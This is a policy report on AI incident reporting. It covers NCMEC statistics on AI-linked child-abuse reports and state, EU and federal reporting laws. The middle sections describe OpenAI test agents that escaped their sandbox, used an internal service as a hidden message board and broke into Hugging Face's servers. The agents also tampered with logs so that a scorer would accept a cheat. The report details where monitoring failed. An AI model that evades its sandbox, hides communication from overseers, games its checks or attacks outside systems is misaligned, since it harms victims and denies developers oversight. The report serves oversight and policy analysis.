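NCMEC's earlier breakdown gave 133,000 for the last row, which left about 70,000 of the 1.5 million reports in no category. The newer figure of 200,000 closes most of that gap, but it also means that nobody can tell what happened in half of the AI-linked reports.

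None of the rows counts how often a model produced CSAM. The second row comes closest, but it combines people who generated an image with people who only had one, which may have been made with another company's software. An attempt in the third row may have failed because the model refused, and the report would then be a record of a safeguard working.

In its yearly report, NCMEC combines the second, third and fourth rows and describes the total as 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. Four fifths of these reports come from the fourth row. A journalist could therefore quote three different NCMEC figures for the same year: 7,000, 182,000 or 400,000.

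Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated material. She relied on an NCMEC official, who had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent only very small numbers of AI-related reports. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, is hard to reconcile with the official's statement. Pfefferkorn was right that the public had misread Amazon's reports, but the evidence no longer supports her conclusion about other companies.

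Better evidence that AI-generated CSAM is increasing comes from Britain, where analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation check each image against the legal definition. They confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The count still depends on how much the analysts search, but it includes only images they have confirmed as AI-generated CSAM.

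### A promise to scan

Amazon links its scanning to a voluntary pledge it joined in April 2024, the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse (the "Safety by Design" pledge). Two non-profits organised the pledge, All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which makes tools for detecting CSAM. Amazon describes its commitments as rules for how it develops, deploys and maintains models. The company scans training data for known CSAM, and it designs and tests its models to make exploitative output less likely.

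Amazon could show that it had kept its promise to scan. An auditor checking the process would have found working software that removed every match before training, and might well have approved it. The auditor would have discovered that 250 out of 251 matches were wrong only by sampling them.

Together, the pledge and the law can make a developer look worse for checking its training data. Scanning made Amazon aware of possible CSAM, which triggered the duty to report it. A developer that never examined its data would have had nothing to report and would have looked better in NCMEC's statistics.

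Other developers have said less about their results. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had scanned training data, found possible CSAM and reported it. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data, and Meta declined to say whether it had found any. Google publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC but not the share related to AI, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

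Amazon's corrected figures are more informative than any of these because they include how many matches it found, how many a person verified and roughly how much data the company scanned. If Amazon also reported the exact amount scanned, the figures would give a usable estimate of how common known CSAM is in web data. That estimate would describe the web more than Amazon's models. The company says it knows of no case in which its models generated such material.

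### Does a legal duty flood the recipient?

Technology companies often argue that broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to find, and NCMEC's experience partly supports this. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, and Discord sent adult pornography and gore. Police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports judged more than 80 per cent of them unusable. Techdirt argues that the law encourages over-reporting, since a company risks penalties if it fails to report but risks little by reporting too much.

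Amazon's reports are a weaker example of flooding than one would expect from their number. They made up 73 per cent of the AI-linked total but only about 5 per cent of everything the CyberTipline received in 2025. They came from a separate account and contained almost nothing to examine. They made the AI-linked total unreliable, but irrelevant reports mixed in with genuine ones, as TikTok's were, probably took up more of investigators' time.

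Pfefferkorn proposes a form that requires companies to specify what part AI played. Childlight, a research institute on child safety, wants separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Both proposals would make the totals easier to interpret. A box for "found in training data" would have cleared up the 2025 misunderstanding within weeks.

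But even if Amazon had ticked that box correctly on a million reports, all of them could still have been false alarms. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was already modernising its reporting system, and that even the best form depends on what companies choose to enter. The option to flag AI had existed since 2023, but companies seldom used it, which supports NCMEC's second point.

Compulsory fields would go further. The law did not require Amazon to say where it had found an image, and requiring a web address would have forced the company to keep that information. But if the system rejected every report without a location, NCMEC would lose some genuine cases in which the company does not know where the user is. It would be safer to accept "unknown" as an answer and publish how often each company gives it.

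NCMEC already does something close to this. It names companies that filed at least 100 reports in a year if more than half of those reports lacked the information needed to locate the offence. The list for 2025 included Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. At first, more than 90 per cent of xAI's 135,000 reports were unusable. NCMEC met xAI's staff and then raised the matter with X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details about users.

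Most of the other improvements followed Grassley's inquiry, which began in April 2026 with letters to eight companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August Amazon had people checking matches from the public web before it filed them, and its reports included source addresses and file names. TikTok had cut its irrelevant reports, and xAI had begun to include the prompts behind generated images. NCMEC credited the inquiry, although it had also noted progress at Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr early in the year. The companies made these changes under existing law, after NCMEC had examined their reports and Grassley had published its findings.

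## The Hugging Face breach: an incident that reporting laws may not have covered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being instructed to. California already required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but the state office that receives those reports concluded that the break-in did not meet the threshold. Companies must report any suspected child abuse material they find, but frontier developers must first decide whether an event fits California's narrow definition, which New York and Illinois have also adopted.

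### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of the breach. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software. To see what its models could do, it had switched off the filters that its public products use to block hacking. It kept each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

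OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Many agents reached the internet through a shared internal service, which they also used as a message board, and searched Hugging Face for solutions.

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left the first note for other agents.
- **26 May:** An agent reached the internet without permission. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour.
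- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.
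- **9–13 July:** The agents attacked outside systems. Dubach, a blogger who relays Hugging Face's timeline, dates their entry into its production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agents were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
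- **19–21 July:** An alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to the agents. They made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

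### What the August reports added

Most of what is known about the weeks before the attack comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also disclosed that it had not used its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations, although it used that software on many training runs. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

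The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an independent report that describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, including by tampering with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

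The investigators examined only what OpenAI agreed to. Greenblatt gives the period in scope as 7–13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, so the public has only OpenAI's account of whether it could have stopped the agents earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

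### Disclosure delay as a metric

The time that passes before anyone outside a company learns of an event is easy to measure once the dates are known, and a pledge or a law could require companies to report it. *Disclosure delay* has two parts:

disclosure delay = time until the company discovers the event + time until it tells someone

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and one more to announce it. The announcement came ten days after the break-in, but 24 days after the June alert and 56 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission. A company free to choose the starting point would presumably count from the break-in or from the moment of discovery.

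| Case | Event | Disclosure | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, disclosed by Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, to the public | 5 |
| Hugging Face break-in, disclosed by OpenAI | 11 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 |
| Earlier warning signs at OpenAI | Late May | August, to the public | More than 60 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July, to the public | At least 91 for an event in April |
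| German website hijacked by OpenAI's agents | May | 4 September, by Reuters | At least 96 |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu, a Turkish news agency. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's ten-day delay now looks unusually short. OpenAI moved quickly partly because the victim had already gone public, which would have made a long silence hard to keep up. Reuters, rather than OpenAI, revealed the German case, which might otherwise still be undisclosed.

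Disclosure delay has a great advantage over a harm rate because it needs no denominator. But it can only be calculated for events that someone has disclosed, so a company that conceals everything has no delays to report. It can also penalise a company for searching its old records. Suppose a company discloses six events in a year, after 2, 5, 9, 12, 20 and 30 days, for an average delay of 13 days. The next year it re-examines its logs and discloses four more events from the same period, each 200 days old. The average for all ten events is 88 days, although the company has done what the public would want. The median is less sensitive and rises from 10.5 days to 25.

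A sensible rule would have companies report the time to discovery separately from the time between discovery and disclosure. The first indicates how good the monitoring is, and the second shows how candid the company is. Companies would count each event in the year it happened, so that late discoveries correct that year's figures instead of distorting later ones.

Legal deadlines usually limit only the time between discovery and reporting. A company that discovers an event after three months and reports it two weeks later has met a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery. The Medicare delay therefore would not by itself show that anyone missed a deadline, even under a law that covered the event.

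### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all combine safety frameworks with incident reporting, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the Hugging Face break-in does not qualify under those three. Nobody was hurt, and there is no report that the agents took a model's weights. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, since for days it did not know what they were doing, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The damage was also far below the laws' threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a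 billion dollars in damage.

That leaves the fourth kind, the *deception clause*, which requires no injury. The break-in had to satisfy all three of its conditions.

**Deception.** Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents' behavior might qualify as deception because the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been trying everything available to solve the task, without hiding anything. The log tampering that METR reported in August makes deception easier to argue, but the clause requires deception aimed at controls or monitoring. The agents escaped the sandbox, which was a control, mainly by exploiting software flaws. They tried to deceive the scorer, which may be neither a control nor a monitor. OpenAI could therefore argue that no single act was both deceptive and aimed at controls or monitoring.

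California's AI law excludes behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exclusion expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena interpret it more narrowly. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as they knew, its designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company. Their interpretation fits the wording better, because the clause excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". The agents also sent their first unauthorised messages during training, when no such evaluation was under way.

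Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and many further events would have to occur before it led to 50 deaths. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm a little, so "materially" has to exclude some increases. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk.

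Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. They also fault this clause for making the duty to report depend on whether an agent deceived its developer or how much risk an episode reveals, which often takes a long investigation to determine. A reporting law is supposed to give the state the facts it needs to start that investigation.

California officials were more definite. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known about the logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the cases at Anthropic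 and Meta did not trigger the law either.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but it would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before July.

### Whether any company filed a report

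There is no public evidence that any developer has filed a critical safety incident report in California, but the reports are confidential, so some may have been filed. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the section that exempts them from the state's public records law. The attorney general and the emergency office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the break-in, but that is not the same as filing a report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

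The reporting duty is light. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The developer must give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the bill text published by Sidley. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a deadline of 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

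If SB 53 had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, counting from the day it made the connection. On 21 July, it told the public everything the form requires. People that month wanted to know things the form doesn't require, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena listed more than a dozen such questions. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of them in its August report, but a California report could legally have left most of them unanswered.

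Arnold and Llerena argue that a purely voluntary system exposes candid companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's attorney general sued it in November over attacks by its agents. A company that had said nothing might have faced neither. KQED noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that their models had never escaped, and Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this. A legal duty to disclose would at least reduce the disadvantage for candid companies, though companies could still differ in how hard they look for incidents.

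### A voluntary code on top of a European duty

The European Union combines a pledge with a binding law. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the largest models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The general-purpose AI code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents involving any model that the Act classes as having systemic risk, but it has to show in some other way that it is complying.

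The code's deadlines depend on the type of harm and start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the American definition, and it would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report. But it may not have applied. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has actually occurred, and it is debatable whether stolen code and credentials count as serious harm to property. The Act also regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only, though GPT-5.6 Sol's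 involvement might be enough to bring the incident under the Act.

The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million penalty. Arnold and Llerena add that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under a formal agreement. American officials could therefore learn of an incident at an American company from the Commission, even if no American law required a report.

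### Testing the thresholds on ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves an international response, drawing on rules in public health, finance, aviation and other fields. They tried the criteria on ten AI incidents. The possible outcomes were *escalate*, *alert* (share information or offer support) and *discard*.

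The framework is a series of gates. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the type of event is in scope. Three kinds of event then trigger immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: theft of model weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This rule is based on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report from the first case. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges any as a group. The remaining gates cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is reversible, and near misses.

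| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using AI | Escalate |
| Mass production of non-consensual deepfakes | Escalate |
| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Military targeting software | Discard |
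| Failure to pass on a warning about a violent user | Discard |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI and was harder to apply to harm that builds up. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, but each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the threshold of 4 for severe harm. The assessors could escalate the case only by grouping the images, and they had to group cases of psychological harm from chatbots in the same way. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, because the scale has no good descriptions for distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding those scores, so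 escalating them seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as much as on the criteria.

One troubling discard involved a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the user, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The framework removed the case at the first gate because AI was not a cause of the shooting. That follows the rule, but a regulator would surely want to know when a company detects a threat and fails to act on it. The framework also discarded the alleged ricin plot, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Like California's deception clause, the criteria in both cases depended on information that may emerge only after someone investigates.

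Gomez and colleagues trace the gaps in existing laws to four common design choices. Legislators require confirmed harm, even where the developer can see only the danger. They treat each incident separately, so thousands of small harms are never considered together. They choose thresholds that are impossible to test in practice, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, or set them so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people doesn't qualify. They also write for events with a beginning and an end, which leaves out constant low-level harm.

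This was a modest test in which the researchers chose the incidents, applied their own criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Because all ten incidents were prominent, the test provides some evidence about what the criteria miss but almost none about how many trivial events they would include.

The paper predates the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in is a useful extra case. The table compares how several possible triggers would have applied to it.

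| Trigger | Source | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Three of the four kinds in the state laws | Not covered |
| Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception clause in the state laws | Doubtful; not covered, according to California |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | EU code of practice | Arguable |
| Loss of control by the developer, with or without harm | Gomez and colleagues | Probably covered |
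| Surprising behaviour, dangerous capability or a failure of safeguards | Arnold and Llerena | Covered |

Arnold and Llerena would still treat loss of control or deception as sufficient reason to report an incident, but would not require either, because both are hard to prove. Their alternative is broad. Taken literally, "surprising behaviour" might cover something at a frontier laboratory every day, so regulators would have to define the term.

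Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's narrow scope and praises it for choosing disclosure over technical mandates, which leaves companies free to experiment. This is a good argument against telling companies how to build their models, but a weaker one against a wider reporting duty. A four-item form takes very little effort to complete, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so legislators can require it for more events and save the narrow definitions for heavier obligations. A flood of reports is a more serious concern, since Amazon's million false alarms inflated the count of AI-linked abuse reports. Agent break-ins at a handful of developers should be much easier to sort, at least while they remain uncommon.

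Support for a broader law has grown in California. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). In November, experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents their proposals as the next steps for the law. The shorter deadline would achieve little without a wider definition of a reportable incident, because it would apply only to incidents that the law requires companies to report.

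### One report and no rate

According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 is meant partly to generate information about AI risks so that later policy can rest on more than guesswork. The report calls for California to ensure it receives sufficient information on serious incidents. But even if more incidents were reportable and the forms required more detail, the result would still be a set of individual reports, from which nobody could calculate how often agents escape.

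Each report would add 1 to the state's total, regardless of the incident's size. If the law had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have filed a single report covering about 1,200 agents on the message board, around 700 of which joined the attack, and 17,613 recorded actions. Another developer might file a single report about one agent that logged in to one server.

The reporting form under these laws also has no field for the total number of runs. The 1,200 agents would account for 1.2 per cent of runs if there were 100,000 in total, but 0.012 per cent if there were 10 million (both totals are invented for illustration). These rates call for different responses.

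From 2027, California's emergency office is to publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, but these will not fill the gap. Anonymity may encourage companies to be candid, but it will prevent readers from comparing developers or tracking one over time. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. A summary that lists no incidents could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the definition or that companies did not comply.

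Other governments have not done much better. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Developers can calculate rates when they want to. OpenAI's August account charts how often agents probed forbidden parts of their environment, and how often they communicated without permission, during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Severe cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This figure, like OpenAI's claim of 65 per cent fewer bad replies to users in distress, is hard to interpret without the starting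 rate.

Outsiders would need extensive access to produce such figures. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run classifiers over a company's training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. A regulator could instead require the developer to count the incidents and have an auditor check a sample.

Under two existing proposals, reporting would not depend on a single incident such as a break-in. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for models in internal use, partly because a company could prepare them without interrupting an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing *tolerance-based monitoring* from finance, where a bank compares its fraud losses with their normal level and issues an alert when they exceed a set limit. AI developers would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before anyone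 could set limits. They would then report any abnormal rise in the rate of a harm.

OpenAI's charts suggest that monthly reporting might have helped. They show the behaviour increasing during training, before any agent had accessed Hugging Face. OpenAI made the charts after the attack, with monitors it had improved for the purpose, so it did not have the same view at the time. But a developer that had to report the rate of this behaviour every month would have had a reason to look for it.

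## The federal proposals of 2026: should incident reporting be mandatory?

California, New York and Illinois have passed incident reporting laws for frontier AI, but the United States has no federal equivalent. In 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would create one. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also covers safety frameworks, audits and emergency orders to suspend a model.

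| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that the Commerce Department designates because their models could threaten national security or public safety | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Triggers | Seven, including dangerous capabilities and some near misses | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
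| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce, who informs congressional leaders | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security; state attorneys general can opt in |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly for large developers; continuing assessment for the very largest |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State reporting laws | Remain in force | Blocked |

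Neither bill appears to have left committee by early December 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action on Moran's bill after its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June. The FRONTIER Act went to that committee and one other in July, and Trahan is now revising it. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

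### What would trigger a report

The FRONTIER Act uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but two of them no longer require death or injury. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control, a term the bill does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds require no harm. It also notes that the sponsors' earlier draft gave developers 15 days to report.

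Moran's list is longer. A developer would have to report if:

- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- someone steals model weights or makes a credible attempt, or a model tries to transfer them out by itself;
- a model could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems;
- a model could seriously help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons;
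- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly accelerate AI research, with serious implications for security;
- one of these events was likely and would have been a serious risk, but only luck prevented it;
- something else happens that the Commerce Department has added by regulation.

The sixth item sensibly defines a near miss. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. If the developer's filter blocks the answer, the safeguard has worked and this item does not apply. If the filter fails and harm is avoided only because the user can't follow the instructions, the developer must report the incident, because nothing the developer did prevented the harm.

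The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable under both bills, but at very different times. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The first item in Moran's bill covers unauthorised access, so a report could have been due in early June, more than a month before the break-in. Like California's law, the bill exempts behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act if it were. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet lost control in May. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when staff linked the agents to Hugging Face, the company would have had to report by 23 July, two days after it told the public.

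Moran also co-wrote a third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it.

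Moran's reporting bill is broad enough to be useful as an early warning, but its breadth could also make it unworkable. Its first item has no severity threshold, so if a developer's agents complete 10 million runs a year and one run in 10,000 includes an attempt to get round a safeguard, the developer would have to send the government 1,000 detailed reports a year, almost three a day. The bill tells the Commerce Department to minimise undue burden, which it could do in part by letting developers group similar events.

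### Counts, rates and state law

Neither bill would require developers to report how many runs or users they had, and neither would lead to published harm rates. Reports under Moran's bill would go to the Secretary of Commerce and be exempt from public records laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the president would receive a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, starting by January 2028.

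A simple count of reports under Moran's bill would be especially hard to interpret because three of the seven triggers concern what a model can do, so the total would mix laboratory findings with break-ins and attempted thefts. It is also unclear when a seven-day deadline would start for a capability, since a capability doesn't occur on a particular date.

Both bills would let officials add questions to the reporting form, so the Commerce Department could ask for the number of runs without a new law. But only developers that have had an incident would fill in the form. If one developer had 5 incidents in 1 million runs and another had none in 20 million, the forms would show a rate of 5 per million, when the rate for the two together is 0.24 per million. It would be better to collect the number of runs in the summary of risks from internal use that the FRONTIER Act would require from large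 developers, normally every three months, even if nothing had gone wrong. These summaries would still leave out use by customers.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have prevented states from filling the gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind the Act was meant to displace. States could not have required developers to report how often their agents escape. They could still have regulated harm to minors, which would probably have let them require figures on teenagers and chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's revised summary of 19 November makes the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the new bill text by the end of the month.

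### The case for a legal duty

A developer usually knows about its own incidents long before the government does. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked whether a developer that discovered a dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem, and proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. Events since then suggest developers' choices vary too much for a voluntary hub to be enough. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in within ten days, but it was Reuters that disclosed an earlier hijacking by OpenAI's agents.

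In other industries, mandatory reporting can give regulators most of their information about incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90 per cent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

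There is also some evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because the prospect of reporting made companies more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, there were 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but the study is more direct evidence on mandatory reporting than Responsible Care is.

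A mandate would also reduce the disadvantage that candid developers face when disclosure is optional, at least for events that their rivals have detected too.

### Liability, secrecy and the incentive to look

Companies and individuals often decline to report because they fear liability. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. The survey recorded intentions rather than actual reporting, but AI companies' lawyers would plausibly feel the same way. Fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to examine even when the company does report an incident.

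Moran's bill would strongly protect developers from having their incident reports used against them. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise that developer. Officials could still use the report to prevent a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could still sue using evidence from other sources. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent protection for incident reports and would let state attorneys general receive them.

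Moran's bill would ban the use of reports as evidence, even in criminal cases, except to enforce the bill's own requirements. It is unclear whether prosecutors could still bring a case like the one against Cruise, the robotaxi company prosecuted for sending a federal agency a false crash report. Congress should settle that before passing the bill.

A harder problem is that both duties begin only when a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that something has happened. Suppose a developer learns of an event and conceals it for 84 days. Under Moran's bill the report would be 77 days late, and the maximum penalty would be $154 million if every day counts as a separate offence. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be 81 days late, and the maximum would be $81 million. In California, the maximum for one violation is $1 million. A developer that never looked for incidents, and so never learned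 of the event, would owe nothing for failing to report it under any of the three.

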